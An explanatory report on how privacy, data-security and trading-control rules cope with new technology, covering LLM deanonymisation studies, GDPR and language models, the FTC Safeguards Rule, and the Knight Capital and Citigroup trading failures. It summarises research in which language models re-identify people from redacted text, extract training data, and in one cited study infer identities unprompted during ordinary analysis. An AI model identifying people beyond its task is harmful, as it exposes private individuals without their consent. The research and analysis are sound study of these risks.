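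Those results mainly concern tables, with columns for age and location. Much of a medical record is free text, where even finding the listed identifiers can be difficult. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which a model trained on one collection of notes found only 39% of the names in another hospital collection, while dictionary-based tools found 97%.

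Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, examined what remains in hospital notes after a standard tool removes the listed identifiers. They ran the tool on 222,949 notes about 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a hospital in New York. They then trained a small language model to guess six facts from each cleaned note: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient lived in a richer or poorer area, and the year and month of the note.

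The model predicted patients' sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. On a scale where 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored 78.4 for predicting their borough. It scored 82.8 with the original notes, so the cleaning had removed little of the information about where patients lived. Predicting borough from the diagnosis alone scored 58.6. That is a problem for any list of identifiers to remove, because a hospital cannot delete the diagnosis and still have a useful medical record.

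Jiang and colleagues next used the guesses to narrow down a patient database and picked one person at random from those who matched. At best, this would find the right patient 0.34% of the time, or about once in 300 attempts. Always guessing the most common answer gave at most 0.0091%. The attacker in this experiment had the hospital's complete patient database, which few outsiders would have, and notes from the same hospital to train on. In other ways the attacker was weak. The model was of a type released in 2018, and it had no web search to help it choose among the matches. The experiment is good evidence that cleaned notes still carry clues to identity, but it says little about how often a real attack would succeed. (Its 0.34% is not comparable with the earlier 0.04%, which counts unique people and not successful matches.)

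Stronger models have done much better on other kinds of text. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues collected 338 profiles from the technology forum Hacker News whose owners had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They deleted the links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each profile to a language model that could search the web. The model correctly named 226 of the people and named the wrong person 25 times, for $1 to $4 per profile.

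In a separate automated matching test, Lermen and colleagues required 99% of matches to be correct. Their system still linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an older method. It linked only 2.8% on a harder task, matching Reddit users across different film communities. The researchers warn that people who link to their own LinkedIn pages are probably easier to identify than people who want to stay hidden.

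In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected the 24 that mentioned a publication and matched six to specific works, at a cost of less than $0.50 and about four minutes per interview. Some of the works were dissertations, which have a single author. Lermen and colleagues later put names to nine of 33 interviews from the same set, although they could not fully verify the matches. Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the release of raw transcripts and that the redaction was a courtesy, not a privacy safeguard.

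Lermen and colleagues point out that the models used clues a skilled investigator would also have noticed, but at a lower cost. Cost and time are factors in the European test, so this drop bears directly on whether data counts as identifiable there, but it makes no difference under the American list. Intent may also matter less than it used to. *AgentDoxx* (2026) cites work by Ko and colleagues in which models inferred identities during ordinary analysis, without being told to identify anyone. It would be hard to argue that a means of identification is unlikely to be used if the data holder's software may use it unprompted.

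A standard that moves is harder to check, however. *RAT-Bench* (2026) is one attempt to measure compliance. A language model guesses personal details from anonymised text, and the benchmark uses the correct guesses to estimate the chance that someone could pick out the right person from the US population. The score depends on which model does the guessing, so a text that passes this year could fail next year. By then thousands of people may have downloaded the dataset, and nobody can recall it. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* also describes the remaining risk as hard to quantify, and discusses secure environments, like those used in the UK, where researchers can study records under additional controls. Those controls protect patients even if the removal of identifiers turns out to be inadequate.

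### Whether a language model contains personal data

The studies so far treat a language model as a tool for identifying people in other data. Whether the model itself is personal data is a separate question. If it is, everyone who stores a copy may have duties under the GDPR, including people who download a model someone else trained.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that a language model does not store personal data. A model breaks text into tokens, which are often parts of words, and stores numbers that represent how tokens relate to one another. In the authority's view, no stored item is information about a particular person, even if the model can produce a sentence about that person. It concluded that storing a model is therefore not processing personal data. On this view, the GDPR still applies to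 training on personal data and to what users type in and get out, but nobody can demand that a developer correct or erase the model itself.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different line in Opinion 28/2024 that December. It advised that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that authorities should decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, or that a user could obtain such data through ordinary queries, on purpose or by accident. The Board assessed both risks by the means reasonably likely to be used, applying the 1995 test to a kind of model its drafters had never seen.

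Hamburg accepted that attackers can sometimes recover training data, but considered this likely to take disproportionate effort, which is one of the exceptions from Breyer. That was already doubtful. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 passages of training text from ChatGPT for about $200, some containing personal details. And users don't need an attack to get a chatbot to state where a well-known politician was born.

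The Board's view fits the identifiability test better, because the test concerns what people can find out, not how a computer stores it. But in practice, Hamburg's view gives everyone a definite answer and doesn't make each downloaded copy a potential breach. Under the Board's approach, a developer has to show that its model is anonymous by testing it against attacks, and the result may not hold once attacks improve. Most general-purpose models would probably fail, since they can readily produce facts about real people.

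### Accuracy and erasure

When a law covers a new technology, its requirements still have to make sense for that technology. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct errors without delay. People can also demand that organisations correct false data about them and, in some circumstances, delete their data. These duties work well for a database. If a bank has the wrong birth date for a customer, an employee can find the record and change it.

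A language model has no such record. What it has learned about a person is spread across a very large number of weights, the adjustable numbers set in training, which also hold everything else it has learned. A developer has three main options, none of them satisfactory:

- It can train the model again without the disputed data, which is very expensive and may not remove a falsehood that the model made up.
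- It can try to make the model "unlearn" the fact, but current methods may leave traces or damage other knowledge.
- It can filter the output, which hides the fact from users but leaves it in the model.

The privacy group noyb has tested these duties through complaints. In April 2024 it complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong birth date for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block information about the person but could not correct the date alone. In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, about a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as murdering two of his children. The invented story included true details, such as his home town.

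A task force on ChatGPT set up by the European Data Protection Board reported in May 2024 that a company cannot use technical impossibility to excuse a breach of the GDPR. This position is consistent, since a developer chose to build a system that cannot correct its facts, but it leaves developers with a legal duty they do not know how to meet in full. The usual case for outcome-based rules assumes that each new technology can reach the old result by new means. That assumption fails here because the means do not yet exist, even though the GDPR states the result clearly enough.

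The phrase "every reasonable step" could allow a regulator to accept a good filter today and expect real deletion once unlearning methods improve. A filter would also prevent most of the harm from a story about an invented murder, because the harm comes from other people reading it. It would do less for someone who wants a true but private fact removed from a model that others can download and run without the filter.

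### Italy's case against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to act against ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante issued an emergency order under a law written before such chatbots existed. In response, OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy for about four weeks and restored it with fuller privacy information, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

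The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced that December. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had breached its duty to be transparent with users, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). A court in Rome suspended the decision on 21 March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, as Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports.

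PPC Land (2026) reports that the court annulled the Garante's decision almost entirely on procedural grounds. It summarises the court's full reasoning, published on 28 May 2026, as a finding that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI at all, not that the company was innocent. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment when Italy began to investigate, but its Irish subsidiary took over responsibility for European users' data in February 2024, before the Garante reached its decision.

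Cross-Border Data Forum says Europe has issued one fine over generative AI, and that it was overturned. That is a slight overstatement, because in 2025 the Garante also fined the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million. The Rome judgment still left open whether OpenAI had a lawful basis for its training. A German court touched on that issue in May 2025, when it refused to stop Meta from training on public posts, but only in preliminary proceedings.

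The weak point in the OpenAI case was the division of work between regulators, which better wording of the identifiability test would not have fixed. Technology made the problem worse because an online service can reach millions of people across Europe before it has an office there. Several authorities may therefore have started work before the GDPR gives one of them the lead.

### The proposal to change the definition

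In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that also contained separate amendments to the AI Act. Under the proposal, whether information was personal for an organisation would depend on the means of identification that the organisation itself was reasonably likely to use. Someone else's ability to identify the person would not be enough. This would have written a version of the relative approach from *EDPS v SRB* into the GDPR.

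The case for the change is that a company should be able to work out its duties from what it knows and can do. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, argues that regulators' "maximalist readings" of the present law made reform necessary. The EU's data protection authorities objected that the new wording would considerably narrow the law. In a joint opinion quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they also argued that a definition should state what personal data is, "instead of what it is not".

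Member states sided with the authorities, and in February 2026 a draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate, dropped the new definition. The digital rights group EDRi welcomed the change in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By September governments were discussing a narrower provision, under which coded data would not be personal for an organisation unable to identify anyone (Tar, 2026, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*). Barczentewicz had complained in June that the Council was cutting the legal text and lengthening the recitals, which would give the same regulators more power to interpret the law.

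The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. The European Parliament had not settled its own position by then. Final negotiations cannot begin until it does, so the existing definition remains in force.

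The Commission's wording would still have tied the definition of personal data to technology, but separately for each holder. A company that could not identify anyone in a file would have had no GDPR duties for that file until it acquired a tool that could. Lermen and colleagues paid so little per profile that many companies may already have such a tool.

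## Reasonable security for customer data at US financial firms

Laws that protect personal data usually require whoever holds the data to keep it secure. How much security is enough changes with what thieves can do. In the US, the Safeguards Rule has imposed this duty since May 2003 on mortgage brokers, payday lenders, tax preparers and many other financial firms that are not banks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, named almost no security techniques when it wrote the rule, then added a list of them in 2021. The FTC has therefore tried both approaches on the same firms, and it has published its reasons for the change.

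### The rule from 2003

The original text, the FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2002), required each firm to have a written security programme "appropriate" to its size and complexity, its activities and the sensitivity of its customer information. The firm had to design the programme reasonably to keep that information secure and confidential. It also had to take certain steps:

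- put one or more employees in charge of coordinating the programme
- identify reasonably foreseeable risks
- design safeguards against those risks and test them regularly
- take reasonable steps to choose service providers that could protect the data, and bind them by contract to do so
- adjust the programme after tests, changes in the business or other relevant events.

The standard is defined by a result, but the required steps are management-based. The rule has never prohibited breaches as such, since a determined thief may get past a good programme. A careless firm may also avoid a breach through luck. Compliance is therefore hard to check, because the presence or absence of the breaches the rule exists to prevent is weak evidence of whether a firm has obeyed it.

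The FTC deliberately left the standard open. Some commenters wanted it to define categories of threat, but it declined because of the "ever-changing nature of the relevant risks". Equifax, which keeps credit records on consumers, wanted the rule to require only "commercially reasonable" safeguards. The FTC refused that too, saying the standard was already flexible. Another commenter suggested that the agency review firms' security practices, but unlike the bank regulators, it had no authority to conduct regular audits.

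### Two decades of new risks

In 2003, a mortgage broker with a dozen employees and 6,000 customers might have kept its files in a locked cabinet and on one office computer. By 2021, it probably kept them in a cloud service that employees could open from home, and a thief in another country could read all of them with one stolen password.

The rule still applied to the broker. It covers customer information "in paper, electronic, or other form", and it required the broker to revise its programme when it moved to the cloud. The standard also still made sense, since a password alone was arguably no longer "appropriate" protection for 6,000 mortgage applications. But the broker could not have learned that from the text, and the FTC would probably never have checked.

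In 2017 Equifax suffered a breach that exposed the data of millions of people. The FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021), the notice that amended the Safeguards Rule, cites a congressional report that named the company's organisation as a major cause. Equifax had divided responsibility for security between two people who reported to different executives. The 2003 version of the rule allowed several coordinators, so this arrangement did not obviously break it. The FTC could still act on the company's wider failures, and in 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by federal agencies and states, including one under the rule. The FTC could therefore enforce the broad standard against a large firm after a notorious breach, but the standard had not prevented that breach.

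Smaller failures were harder to find. Until May 2024 the rule did not require firms to tell the FTC about a breach. Its staff could look for notices that firms had sent to consumers or state officials, but the FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2023) acknowledges that such searches could not guarantee finding every breach. So for two decades the agency had neither inspections nor a reliable list of incidents to help it enforce a standard that called for judgment.

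### LabMD and the limits of a "reasonable" order

A 2018 court case exposed a different problem with broad security duties. The FTC brought its case against LabMD, a medical testing company, under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, not under the Safeguards Rule. A billing manager had unwittingly shared confidential patient documents that included names, birth dates and social security numbers, according to WBK Firm's *Eleventh Circuit Invalidates FTC Cease and Desist Order Requiring “Reasonable” Cybersecurity Measures*.

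An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's complaint against LabMD, but the agency's commissioners reversed that decision. They ordered LabMD to set up and maintain a reasonable and comprehensive security programme, according to *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Cybersecurity Order Against LabMD* (2018) by Ropes & Gray, the law firm that represented the company. The order's wording was close to the Safeguards Rule's. In June 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the order as unenforceable.

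The court's reasoning depends on what happens when someone disobeys an order. The FTC would have to ask a court to enforce it and provide "clear and convincing evidence" of a violation. The Washington Legal Foundation (2018), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, reports the court's view that the FTC could never prove unreasonableness by that standard. Suppose LabMD had encrypted its files but let every employee open them. An expert for the FTC might testify that a reasonable programme limits access, and an expert for LabMD might testify that a small laboratory doesn't need such limits. The judge couldn't use the order to decide between them, and so would have to invent a requirement and then punish LabMD for not having followed it. Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order* (2018) quotes the court's finding that the order required a "complete overhaul"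 of the company's security but included "precious little about how this is to be accomplished".

Hunton's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Data Security Order* explains that the court assumed, for the sake of argument, that LabMD's failure to provide reasonable security was an unfair practice. The court objected only to the remedy, and did not bar statutes or regulations from requiring reasonable security. Courts routinely decide whether past conduct was reasonable, for example in negligence cases, but an order that tells one company what to do in future, under threat of punishment, has to be more precise.

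The ruling means someone has to turn a broad standard into definite instructions before a court will compel a particular firm to follow them. Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) notes that most of the FTC's existing data-security settlements contained similar wording, and suggests that future orders may have to address specific deficiencies found in an investigation. Such orders are easier to enforce, but each binds only one firm, usually comes after the damage is done, and addresses the weaknesses the firm had at the time.

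### The list added in 2021

The FTC began reviewing the Safeguards Rule in September 2016, well before the LabMD ruling. It proposed detailed amendments in April 2019, and the commissioners adopted them by three votes to two on 27 October 2021. They modelled the amendments on the cybersecurity rules of New York's financial regulator, according to JD Supra's *FTC Sharpens Its Cyber Enforcement Tool* (2021). The additions took effect by June 2023, and the FTC added breach reporting that autumn, according to Honigman's *FTC Adds Data Breach Reporting Requirement to Its GLB Safeguards Rule* (2023). The table compares the original rule with the text in force in August 2026, taken from *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

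| Subject | Rule from 2003 | Amended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Person responsible | One or more employees coordinate the programme | One "Qualified Individual" oversees it and reports to the board in writing at least once a year |
| Encryption | No specific duty | Encrypt all customer information in storage and when sending it over outside networks |
| Logging in | No specific duty | Multi-factor authentication for anyone who uses a system connected to customer information |
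| Testing | "Regularly" | Continuous monitoring, or a simulated attack every year and a scan for known flaws at least every six months |
| Old data | No deadline | Dispose of it within two years of last use, unless the firm has a legitimate need for it |
| Breaches | No report to the FTC | Report within 30 days if unencrypted data on 500 or more consumers is taken |

Multi-factor authentication requires users to prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a token; and a physical characteristic, such as a fingerprint.

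Even these items leave firms some choice. A firm that cannot feasibly encrypt its data may use other effective controls if its Qualified Individual approves them. That person may also approve an alternative to multi-factor authentication if it is "reasonably equivalent or more secure". The FTC says the rule now combines design standards, such as encryption, with the performance standard it already had, reasonable security.

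The old standard still applies, so a firm may do everything on the list and break the rule anyway. Some commenters asked for a safe harbour for firms that follow an outside standard, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's cybersecurity framework. The FTC declined because it would have had to keep checking whether that standard was still good enough. This avoided a safe harbour that could go out of date, as HIPAA's list of identifiers did.

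The FTC made its breach reporting rule depend less on firms' judgment. It first proposed that firms report an incident if it affected at least 1,000 consumers and misuse of their information had happened or was reasonably likely. The FTC then concluded that "misuse" was ambiguous and that firms could avoid reporting by underestimating its likelihood. Under the final rule, firms must report when someone acquires the information of at least 500 consumers without permission, whether or not misuse is likely. If an intruder could see unencrypted data, the firm must presume that the intruder took it unless reliable evidence shows otherwise.

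### Why the FTC wanted a list, and why firms objected

The bank regulators' guidelines don't require most banks to encrypt stored data, and commenters asked the FTC why other firms should face a stricter rule. The FTC's best argument was that examiners visit banks regularly and can judge whether each bank's security is adequate. The FTC has no such examiners, so its rule "must be usable" by firms that never speak to the regulator. On this view, a broad standard needs someone to interpret it for each firm, and where nobody does, the rule has to be more specific. The argument is persuasive, but showing how much the examiners achieve would require comparing breaches at banks and other lenders.

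The FTC also argued that many of the new requirements were so basic that firms complying with the old rule would already meet them. If so, the old standard already required roughly the right things, and the problem was that firms could not tell what it required, or could safely ignore it. The cost of the new requirements would then depend on how many firms had been complying with the old rule, which nobody knew.

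Industry groups objected that the list was too prescriptive, would soon be out of date and would make firms spend money on steps that their own risk assessments didn't call for. Cisco, which makes network equipment, agreed that multi-factor authentication was good practice but warned that it might become outdated, leaving compliant firms poorly protected. The FTC replied that the rule required only that firms use several factors, a principle it thought unlikely to become obsolete soon, and promised to adjust the rule if that changed.

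Small firms objected to the cost. Some commenters expected to have to hire a security chief for more than $100,000 a year. Pawnbrokers argued that simulated attacks were too expensive for shops whose staff would probably notice an intruder in their records. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, which speaks for small firms within the federal government, said the FTC had too little data on costs and benefits. The FTC dropped the title "chief information security officer". It also made clear that the person need only be qualified for the firm's own systems and may work for an outside contractor.

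The FTC also exempted firms with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers from several duties, including the testing schedule and the written risk assessment and incident response plan. Car dealers wanted a limit of 100,000. The FTC chose to count consumers instead of revenue or employees because a tiny firm can hold a lot of sensitive data. These changes address much of the complaint about cost, but a mortgage broker with 6,000 customers gets no exemption.

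### How well the list has aged

The encryption requirement changes as cryptographic standards change. The FTC first proposed to define encryption only by its effect, as a process that makes data very hard to read without a key. After comments from researchers at Princeton, it added that the process must be "consistent with current cryptographic standards". When standards bodies retire a method, firms have to stop relying on it, even if the FTC doesn't amend the rule. The requirement is weakest between the discovery of a flaw and a change in the standards. The breach-reporting duty also exempts encrypted data if the key is safe. A thief could therefore copy a file today and decrypt it years later, after the method fails, and the firm would not have had to report the theft.

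The definition of multi-factor authentication has aged less well, because it accepts any two types of factor without ranking them. A code sent by text message can qualify, even though a criminal can get it by persuading a phone company to transfer the victim's number, or by building a fake login page that passes the password and code to the real site within seconds. Physical security keys that check the website's address resist the fake page. Voice recognition also counts as a physical characteristic, although software can now imitate a voice from a short recording.

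The FTC foresaw part of this problem. Several commenters asked it to approve text messages explicitly, but it refused because firms might treat approval as a safe harbour and stop considering the risks. Firms must still ask whether text messages are good enough for the data they protect. That duty comes from the rule's general, outcome-based standard. As the named technique weakens, firms must rely more on that standard, which brings back the old uncertainty about what is reasonable.

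The testing intervals are the most exposed to AI, which can search software for flaws much faster than human experts. If a firm scans its systems on 1 February and someone publishes a serious flaw on 10 February, the next routine scan may not come until August. In 2021 the FTC accepted that two scans a year might miss new threats, so it also required a scan whenever a firm has reason to know of circumstances that could materially affect its security. A widely publicised flaw in software the firm uses would probably qualify. But the rule describes these scans as a search for "publicly known" flaws, so they offer little protection against an attacker whose AI model has found an unpublished one. Firms can instead use continuous monitoring, which may at least detect the intrusion.

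The FTC's promise to adjust the rule helps only if the agency acts quickly. The rule's last major revision took almost seven years, from the first request for comments in September 2016 until the main requirements applied in June 2023. As of August 2026, the rule still had the 2021 definition of multi-factor authentication and the 2021 testing intervals.

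## Controls on automated trading

The FTC argued that a broad standard can work where examiners visit firms regularly and judge their safeguards. Share trading is a good test of that argument because brokers and investment banks are regularly supervised, and a weak control can fail publicly within minutes.

Programs now decide when to buy and sell, and they can send an order in microseconds (millionths of a second). A human trader who misunderstands an instruction can place a few wrong orders before someone notices, but a faulty program can place thousands within seconds. By 2010 many brokers also let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's identity. Traders called this "naked access" when the orders skipped the broker's checks. WilmerHale's *A Return to Modesty* (2010), a law firm's memo, reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock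 markets, had grown concerned that not all brokers were controlling the risks.

### The Market Access Rule

The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, and most of it took effect in July 2011. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar trading system, or that give customers access to one. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires controls "reasonably designed" to limit the broker's financial exposure. In particular, the controls must block two kinds of order:

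- orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a credit or capital limit set in advance
- erroneous orders, which the broker must catch by rejecting those that exceed suitable limits on price or size, or that look like duplicates.

The rule also has management-based parts. The broker must describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

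The rule lets each broker set its own limits. According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), choosing a limit requires "reasonable business judgment", though a broker should be ready to show why it chose that limit. The rule also doesn't specify any software or testing method. But the broker must keep the controls under its own direct control, with a narrow exception for some non-financial checks. If any electronic system helps to carry out a trade, the pre-order checks must be automatic.

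The drafters had automated trading in mind, so the technology shift that tests this rule is the more recent arrival of AI agents that trade. An earlier, related test came soon after the rule, when familiar technology failed in a way nobody had listed.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones for the exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the router's failure back nine years.

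1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. It did not test whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.
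4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work.

Before the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. While the router was still trading, staff tried to fix this by removing the new code from the other seven servers, but that made the problem worse because it left them with the old code too.

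In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

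### Applying a general standard to an unlisted failure

In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The rule does not mention servers, unused code or software updates. The table shows how the SEC applied the rule's general wording to Knight's main failures.

| What Knight lacked | Duty the SEC applied |
|---|---|
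| A check on orders leaving the router, such as a comparison with the orders that had entered it | Block erroneous and duplicate orders |
| A capital limit for the whole firm that stopped orders automatically | Block orders beyond limits set in advance |
| A second person to check new code, and guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system | Have controls reasonably designed to manage the risks of market access |
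| A review that asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned | Review regularly whether the controls work |

The SEC also faulted Knight because its written description of its controls was incomplete and its chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply.

The third row shows both the strength and the weakness of a broad standard. The standard let the SEC penalise a failure that no drafter would have thought to list. The SEC said that a simple double-check could have prevented the disaster, but that was much easier to see afterwards. Before the rule took effect, Knight's staff concluded that the firm complied. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that those worked, which is a poor way to find a missing one. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. The firm fixed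 the system involved without checking whether others could send bad orders.

The rule did explicitly require a capital limit. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but nothing stopped the router when the account passed it. Staff had to watch a screen that did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. An automatic stop at the limit would probably have ended the episode early. It would have worked equally well against a typing error or a malicious employee, so the drafters could require a limit on the size of a loss without foreseeing its cause.

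The SEC had an easier task than the FTC had with LabMD because it was judging past conduct. Knight also settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the SEC's interpretation. The SEC added specific requirements to the general standard for Knight's future conduct. Knight had to hire an independent consultant to review its systems, and then carry out the consultant's recommendations or alternatives the consultant approved.

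### Europe's longer list and Citigroup's basket

European rules specify much more. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) has applied since January 2018, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU. Among other things, an investment firm that trades by algorithm must:

- test its algorithms away from live systems and ensure that they do not "behave in an unintended manner"
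- have a designated person review every material change to live trading systems
- block orders with unusual prices, values or sizes, and automatically disable a system after a set number of repeated executions
- monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds
- be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality"
- assess its own compliance every year, and test its systems at twice the highest volumes of the previous six months.

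The second and third items would have helped Knight. But even this list leaves the most important numbers to the firm, which must decide what counts as an "uncommonly large" order.

An error at Citigroup's London trading company showed how much depends on those decisions. On 2 May 2022, a trader there wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed that amount into the field for the number of units, which created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

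The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why the trader's screen was falsely reassuring. The regulator supervises banks and the largest investment firms. A price feed was down, so the system used a price of minus one, and the field that the trader checked showed minus 58 million, which looked about right. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden.

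Automatic controls stopped most of the basket. They blocked $255 billion before an algorithm began selling the rest in small pieces, and suspended another $163 billion during the next 14 minutes. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million, and an index of European stocks fell just over 4% within five minutes.

Controls that relied on people did much worse. The system produced 284 alerts within seconds about oversized orders, but the desk covering for absent colleagues did not escalate them. A second monitoring team emailed that desk 20 minutes after the trader had noticed the mistake and cancelled the order. The team got no reply and followed up four hours later.

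Citigroup's London desk had no automatic block on the total value of a basket, which would have stopped the whole order. Its New York desk had had one since May 2013. The two regulators together fined the firm £61.6 million, after discounts for settling. The breaches they found were mainly of broad duties, such as having "effective systems and controls" to prevent erroneous orders, so the longer list had not made the general standard redundant.

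### Preventing harm or punishing it

Regulators found that Knight had been breaking the rule since July 2011, more than a year before its router failed, and Citigroup since April 2018, long before its own accident. The standard applied throughout, but nobody penalized either firm for breaching it until the market had moved.

Citigroup's weaknesses were known before its trader's error, whereas Knight's might have escaped attention because the rule was new. The PRA had raised concerns about Citigroup's controls every year from 2018, and in August 2020 it wrote to firms about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. In March 2021 Citigroup's self-assessment found weaknesses on all 11 issues in that letter and listed 59 actions to fix them. Two months later, in a fault much like Knight's, a software bug switched off a check for duplicate orders, and the firm generated more than a million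 orders for a single stock. Citigroup fixed the bug within two days but was still working through its wider programme a year later, when the trader typed 58 million into the wrong field.

This weakens the FTC's argument about examiners. Citigroup's supervisors understood the standard, explained it to the firm and identified the right weakness, but they let the firm keep trading while it made slow progress. A supervisor that can see a missing control also needs a deadline for fixing it and a penalty it can impose before an accident happens.

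The penalties probably gave the firms little extra incentive to prevent faults. Knight's was less than 3% of what it had lost. Citigroup's fines were larger than its trading loss, but a firm that stands to lose hundreds of millions of dollars from a fault already has a strong reason to prevent one. The case for regulation rests more on the harm to others, such as investors who traded at distorted prices, and on the chance that a failing broker would spread its losses.

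The rules may still have prevented some errors. Citigroup's automatic controls stopped about 94% of the mistaken basket, although the firm might have installed them even if the law hadn't required it. Enforcement cases also leave out the bad orders that controls rejected. A fair test would compare the rate of serious errors before and after the rules, or between similar markets with and without them.

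Regulators can also look for weaknesses before anything goes wrong. In August 2025 the FCA published a review of ten firms that trade with their own money. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that most of the firms understood their duties, but the FCA found shortcomings in governance, testing, deployment and surveillance. According to Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*, the FCA added no new rules and told firms to be ready to show that they met the existing ones.

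### Trading by AI agents

Older trading algorithms follow a strategy someone wrote, or adjust a few numbers within it. An AI agent can read the news, choose a strategy and place the orders itself. *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that at least ten brokers had connected such agents to live client accounts by July 2026.

SEC staff wrote in 2014 that the US rule covers all orders, whether a person enters them or a computer generates them. A broker must therefore apply its limits to orders from a customer's AI agent just as it would to the customer's own. The rule's scope has lasted well because it depends on who has access to the market, not on how anyone decides to trade.

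Investor protection is less settled, since an agent can stay within every limit and still make foolish trades with someone's savings. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that lawmakers questioned the SEC about the safety of AI trading tools after Robinhood, a retail broker, introduced them. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on a House committee asked SEC chairman Paul Atkins for the agency's view and raised the issues of brokers' responsibilities and AI developers' accountability.

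In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, a speech to an industry audience in June, Rathi (2026), chief executive of the UK's FCA, said that legislation "will never keep up" with the technology. Rathi expected some areas still to need detailed rules, but said that in others "traditional rule-making simply won't work anymore", and insisted that accountability for outcomes must remain clear. In July the FCA published the Mills Review of AI in retail finance. According to CMS's summary, *The Mills Review*, the review found the present framework broadly sound but likely to come under strain as AI gains autonomy.

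FMSB (2026), an industry standards body for financial markets, is more relaxed about the risks and argues that existing controls, including banks' checks on their models, already manage many of them. It recommends monitoring what a complex model does over trying to explain its reasoning. The Knight and Citigroup cases support that advice, because a firm can limit orders without knowing why a system sent them. A firm can test a fixed algorithm on past market data, but testing an agent that chooses its own strategy is harder because the agent may meet a situation that no test included.

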